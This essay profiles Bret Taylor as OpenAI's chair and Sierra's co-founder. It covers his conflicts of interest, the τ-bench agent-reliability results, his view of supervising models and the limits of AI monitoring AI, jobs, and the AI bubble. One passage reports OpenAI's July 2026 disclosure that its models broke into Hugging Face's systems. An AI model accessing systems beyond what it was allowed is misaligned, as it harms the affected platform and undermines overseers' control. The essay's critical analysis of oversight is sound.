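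The *OpenAI Report Card*, which came out a year after the agreements, goes further. It is probably by EyesOnOpenAI, which the Economic Security Project describes as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. The *Report Card* refers to a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as its own, and EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta that month about OpenAI leaders' stakes in the chip company Cerebras, as Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

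The Report Card lists Sierra's Frontier partnership as part of "a pattern of self-dealing", alongside two much more detailed cases. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. OpenAI has also discussed buying power from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion. For Sierra, the Report Card cites only the partnership and Taylor's two posts, which establish a conflict of interest. Showing self-dealing would require evidence that Taylor influenced the partnership or that Sierra got better terms than the other partners, and the Report Card offers none.

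They also cite a House Oversight Committee investigation. The committee's May 2026 letter concerns Altman and does not name Taylor or Sierra. Taylor is involved mainly because he has to supervise Altman. It is awkward for a chair whose own company does business with OpenAI to be strict about the chief executive's investments.

OpenAI has answered its critics in general terms. Responding to an earlier letter from California nonprofits, a spokesman said the board intended to strengthen the nonprofit, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. OpenAI made a fuller case in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit against the company, Altman and Brockman. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 percent of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than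 the Foundation has over OpenAI's business. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that OpenAI's structure is highly unusual, but it doesn't address Taylor's own conflict of interest. Taylor's fullest answer on that seems to be the one he gave Robison in 2024.

### Taylor's record as chair

Taylor had dealt with Musk before, as chair of Twitter during Musk's hostile bid in 2022, and Fortune (2025) suggested that the experience might help when Musk turned on OpenAI. In February 2025 a consortium led by xAI, Musk's competing AI company, made a formal offer for OpenAI, and the board rejected it. Taylor later testified that the offer surprised him. Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that Taylor found an attempt by for-profit investors to buy the nonprofit "contradictory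 to the spirit of the lawsuit". Altman also opposed Musk's control, so the episode is weak evidence of how Taylor would act if the mission required him to overrule Altman.

Musk's suit accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury found he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The ruling concerned only timing, so it did not settle the argument between Hemel and Musk's expert, David Schizer, who had testified that OpenAI's governance departed from nonprofit customs.

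Taylor's testimony at the trial gave his critics more grounds for criticism than the verdict did. A lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He said the business was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the business. Taylor's answer was accurate about research, which was what the lawyer had asked about. But it is odd for the Foundation's chair to credit the business with ensuring safety when the Foundation's committee can stop a release.

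The review also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the business, although it had hired people to give away its money. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026. As chair, Taylor shares responsibility for both gaps. The board's oversight faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The reviewers could not establish what part, if any, the safety committee had played beforehand.

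Christiano's appointment on 9 September strengthened that committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. Christiano votes on the Foundation's board but only observes the business's board. This arrangement also met a condition in the agreements, which had given OpenAI a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

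The Report Card dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over safety. But a board looking only for good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to object to a release, even if the timing may well have been convenient. The Report Card's criticism of the overlap between the boards is stronger, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Taylor, still sit on the board of the business they are supposed to oversee.

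## What Taylor and Bavor say about agents and AI risk

Taylor expects most companies to deal with customers mainly through their own AI agents. In late February 2026, he told John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that a company's agent will be "the vast majority of their digital interactions", including phone calls. On Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, he compared agents to websites in 1994. He said a bank that launched a site early gained no lasting advantage, since every other bank soon had one, but a bank without one would have been in trouble.

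Taylor's economic argument is that cheap agents would let companies talk to all their customers. In The Verge's *Sierra CEO Bret Taylor* (2025), a September podcast interview, he said that most consumer brands earn less from an average customer than it costs to answer one phone call, so many make their phone numbers hard to find. He told Collison about a retailer whose customers began contacting it two or three times as often once it had a Sierra agent. The retailer saved little money, but Taylor says its chief executive was delighted.

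This forecast is convenient for a company that sells agents, and it is not yet true of Sierra's own customers. Taylor says most of them start with one channel and a few kinds of request.

### When an agent goes off script

Taylor discusses invented answers more concretely than any other fault. He told Collison that they are harder to prevent for a famous brand than for an obscure one. A model trained on thousands of web pages about a well-known retailer may answer from that training, even though the retailer may have changed its policy since. If the company wasn't in its training data, the model usually has to look things up. Over half of Sierra's customers have more than $1 billion in revenue, so this problem affects much of its business.

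Other faults are more mundane. A voice agent may stop talking because it mistakes a car horn for an interruption, or mishear one digit of an account number. On the Latent Space podcast, Taylor said it is "almost impossible" to specify a product when nobody is sure of the technology's limits. He and Bavor both cite Air Canada's invented refund policy. According to Farnam Street's summary of another interview, Taylor argues that accuracy matters more once an agent speaks for a brand.

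Taylor's main remedy is a supervising model, which inspects the agent's reasoning and sends bad decisions back with notes. He illustrates this with a calculation he admits is "a little simplistic". If the agent and the supervisor are each right 90 percent of the time, together they are right 99 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the agent gets 100 wrong, the supervisor catches 90 of those, and 10 get through.

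The calculation holds only if the supervisor is good at spotting the errors this agent makes. Two language models that learned from much the same text may misread a returns policy in the same way. If the supervisor catches only half the errors, the pair is right 95 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent, an agent that takes a million calls a year, as Guardian Life plans for its dental benefits, would get 10,000 wrong. Taylor told The Verge that customers can refinance a home through a Sierra agent with no human in the loop. No employee would then be there to notice a mistake.

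Bavor was more guarded in his mid-2024 interview with Sequoia. He made the same case for supervisors, but still called hallucination an unsolved problem.

The founders publicly describe two failures, Air Canada's and that of an early Sierra prototype that made up an order number. In the 2025 and 2026 interviews, Taylor doesn't describe any mistakes by Sierra agents that were already serving customers. The figures he gives Collison are for cases automated (70 to 90 percent) and customer satisfaction, and they don't include the number of wrong answers. The lack of reported mistakes is weak evidence that the agents seldom fail, because most people who get a wrong answer about a refund never start a legal case like the one that made Air Canada's error famous.

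### τ-bench

Sierra's researchers have published better evidence about how often agents fail, though it tests the underlying models, not Sierra's product. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, a shop and an airline, each with a database, software tools and a written policy. The shop has 1,000 orders and 115 test tasks, and the airline has 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see, so the agent has to ask what the customer wants.

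In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under her script, she takes whichever option saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and tells her the two figures, $54.04 and $41.64. It could also pass despite breaking the shop's rules, for example by issuing the return before she confirms it, so the scores may somewhat overstate the models' performance.

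The researchers also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has about a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, which is practically 100 percent for the same agent and eight attempts. Pass@k makes sense for code, because a programmer can test eight versions and keep the one that runs, but a caller gets only one attempt, and a large shop has thousands of callers with the same request.

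The 43 percent assumes that every task is equally hard. An agent that always solved nine tasks out of ten and always failed the tenth would score 90 percent on a single attempt and still score 90 percent over eight. The gap between the two scores shows how erratic an agent is. GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, solved 61 percent of the shop tasks per attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2 percent of the time. The actual figure was just under 25 percent, because it was dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on many others.

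At the airline, GPT-4o solved only 35 percent of the tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, its score in the shop fell only from 61 to 57 percent, which suggests that it had relied mostly on common sense and made little use of the policy. At the airline, where the baggage and fare rules are harder to guess, the score fell from 33 to 11 percent. Relying on common sense over the policy resembles the fault Taylor sees with famous brands, where the model answers from what it has already learned. It also gives reason to doubt his 99 percent figure, since a supervisor with the same fault would let the same errors through.

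The paper concluded that even the best models were "far from being reliable for use in real-world settings". Sierra had launched four months earlier, with its agents already serving customers. The finding is compatible with that deployment if the layers Sierra adds to the models make its agents reliable enough, and the paper does call for more sophisticated designs than the simple ones it tested. The conclusion also suited Sierra, which sells those added layers. Bavor gave the researchers feedback on their drafts.

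The researchers have since made the test harder. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecoms company where the customer also has tools, as in technical support calls where the caller has to do part of the work. Scores dropped significantly when agents had to guide a customer instead of doing everything themselves. A third version followed in March 2026, according to the release dates listed by Barres, one of its developers. Sierra says this version tests whether agents can work from large collections of internal documents and hold live voice conversations.

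Scores on the older kinds of task have risen sharply. In spring 2026 Sierra reported that the best text models scored about 85 percent on a single attempt. Voice agents rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent the following April. These figures are not strictly comparable with 2024 scores because the test has changed. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models that uses the benchmark, notes that the latest release includes more than 75 corrections to the shop and airline tasks, so part of the improvement may come from fixing faulty questions.

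The new banking test, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among a bank's documents, was much harder. Sierra reported about 63 percentage points still to gain, which puts the best model at roughly 37 percent. Newer models have come out since and probably do better. But Sierra was already selling agents to banks and mortgage lenders at the time, and Taylor was naming Rocket Mortgage, where an agent can originate a loan, as his most impressive customer. A lender can narrow the task and add checks that the test leaves out, but outsiders cannot tell how much those checks help without results for the agents that lenders use.

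### AGI and catastrophic risk

Taylor told The Verge in 2025 that he would call a system AGI if it matched or exceeded human intelligence at digital work in almost all domains. He didn't count delays that intelligence can't remove, such as the length of a clinical trial. In an earlier version of his definition, reported by Farnam Street, the system had to match or beat a person at any task a person can do at a computer, including tasks it wasn't trained for.

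Taylor also said that AGI had already arrived by the definition he would have used three years before. The admission is frank but awkward for OpenAI's board, whose mission depends on a term that Taylor, its chair, has redefined as models improved.

Taylor told Collison that a director's "sole duty" at OpenAI is to that mission, and that he finds this clarifying. That is true of the nonprofit's board, but the business's board may weigh investors' interests except on safety and security. He said it was impossible to leave OpenAI's board meetings uninspired, because every researcher there was trying to build safe AGI. He did not discuss whether they are succeeding, which a chair also has to ask.

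Taylor's most substantial remarks on safety came when The Verge's interviewer asked why people had started talking about superintelligence. He said the word was useful because it raised the practical question of how people can monitor a system that reasons better than they do. He proposed using technology to monitor technology, as aircraft and cars already do with processes too fast for a person to follow. He left open whether a human must understand such a system or whether a supervising AI's understanding would be enough.

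That is Sierra's approach to refunds on a much larger scale, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can test an altimeter against the true height, and Sierra's researchers can grade an agent because they know what the database should look like at the end. Nobody has a similar way to check a system that is smarter than its makers, and an AI supervising it might share its faults. Taylor called this an important area of research, so he may well accept these limits. Both interviews took place before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so they don't show what he thought of it.

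Otherwise Taylor says little about catastrophe. In more than an hour and a half with Collison, he did not discuss AI-made weapons or people losing control of AI, though Collison did not ask about them. When Collison asked for predictions for 2026, Taylor said that much of the talk about AI concerned "what could go wrong", and he hoped for a scientific discovery that would show the public what could go right. He was relaxed about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that he called "mildly unhinged and insecure". He said he loved the chaos of it, although Sierra's customers pay for predictable agents.

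Taylor also says little about regulation. According to Farnam Street's summary, he argues that Western democracies must lead in AI if AGI is to benefit humanity, while balancing safety against international competition. This is close to an argument for speed and fits OpenAI's interests, but it leaves open what any law should require of OpenAI or its rivals. When Taylor brings up regulation in the Verge interview, he means the existing rules for banks and insurers, which he treats as a reason to buy a platform with good guardrails.

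But Taylor also told Collison that if the industry "paused model development", existing models could still produce trillions of dollars of value. He was arguing for companies like Sierra that apply the models, not for a pause. Still, his remark weakens the common objection that slowing down would forfeit most of AI's economic benefits, and it comes from the chair of OpenAI, which builds frontier models.

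### Jobs, especially in call centres

Taylor talks about work far more readily, often using himself as the example. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's chairman says ChatGPT is 'obviating' his own job*, reported that he also likened AI to an "Iron Man suit" for workers. A few weeks later he told The Verge about *Hidden Figures*, a film in which a woman who does calculations for the US space programme learns to operate the new IBM computer to keep her job. "I'm a calculator basically," he said. He expects that within a couple of years an AI agent will be able to match his own best-known feat, rewriting Google Maps in a weekend.

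By February 2026 Taylor was arguing that it is wrong to think of AI as replacing people. In his view, AI takes over processes, such as signing up a new supplier, which might involve the legal, finance and IT departments and take 17 days. He added that much of the economy involves physical work, and that a superintelligent model would do little for a florist. Collison was not entirely convinced, and pointed out that much of the economy is office work and that the payments company Block had announced the day before that it was laying off nearly half its staff because of AI. Taylor replied that companies would get more from AI once they reorganised around processes. This explains why the gains have been slow to appear, but not whether the people who now carry out those processes will keep their jobs.

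He says that AI agents in call centres take the easy cases and leave staff the harder ones, and that one of Sierra's customers reported its own staff were more satisfied as a result. He also cites cash machines, which did not reduce the number of bank branches because banks found new work for the people in them. He concedes that the comparison is overused. It is also imperfect, because a cash machine took over one part of a teller's job, while Sierra's agent is meant to handle the whole call.

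An agent could create work for call-centre staff, but only if demand grows enormously and the extra cases are as hard as the old ones. If an agent resolves 80 percent of a company's cases, and the rest take staff twice as long as the average case used to, staff work 40 percent of their former hours. If customers also contact the company three times as often, as some did at Taylor's retailer, the hours rise to 120 percent of the old total. Such growth in demand seems unlikely to be typical. Taylor says some of Sierra's customers are very focused on cutting costs, and a company saves most of the $10 to $20 it spends on a call only by paying for fewer hours of human work.

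### Whether AI is a bubble

In March 2024, Taylor said the industry was about to invest in infrastructure "at a pace that no one's seen before" (Fortune, 2024). By September 2025, Sam Altman had said that AI was in a bubble, and The Verge's interviewer asked Taylor whether he agreed. "Oh, absolutely, yes," he replied. Taylor also predicted that many people would lose a lot of money, according to *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman’s belief* (Rogelberg, 2025).

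Taylor thinks a bubble and a real transformation can happen together, as they did with the internet. Webvan, an early grocery delivery company, failed, but Instacart later built a healthy business on a similar idea. Many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and their successors used the cable. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn't Be All Bad* (2025), he looked back on the boom from Stanford, where he had been a student in 1999. The comparison with the internet is reasonable for society as a whole, although the investors who paid for the cable lost money. It may also be too favourable to AI, because computer chips go out of date much faster than fibre.

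The Verge's interviewer also raised an MIT study which found that many companies were getting no results from their spending on AI. Taylor objected that it combined companies building their own AI tools with companies buying finished ones. The distinction matters, and it favours Sierra, which sells finished tools. He said that "basically 100%" of Sierra's customers who try its platform go on to use it. But customers can use the platform without earning a return, and the study was about returns.

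Taylor admitted to worrying about his own business. When Collison asked him in February whether Sierra was "short AGI", meaning that it would lose out if models became good enough for companies to do without it, he said, "The short answer is I don't know." He then argued that a head of customer service wants a solution to a problem rather than a bare model, just as companies still buy specialised software although Amazon and Microsoft could in theory make all of it. That is plausible, but OpenAI was already selling more than a bare model with Frontier, which it had launched earlier that month.

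The funding announcement that Taylor and Bavor both signed in November 2026 was more confident. They acknowledged the fear that AI investment won't earn an adequate return, but wrote, "Our experience tells a different story." As evidence, they listed 16 customers with roots in the nineteenth century or earlier, from BNY (1784) to Cox Automotive (1898), and said that some of the oldest and most regulated companies were adopting AI fastest.

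Taylor had not necessarily changed his mind, since he had always said that the technology would pay off for some. But his emphasis had shifted while he was asking investors to value Sierra at 75 times its ARR. The list is good evidence that cautious companies want agents, but it doesn't show whether investors are paying too much for the companies that supply them, which is what people usually mean by a bubble.
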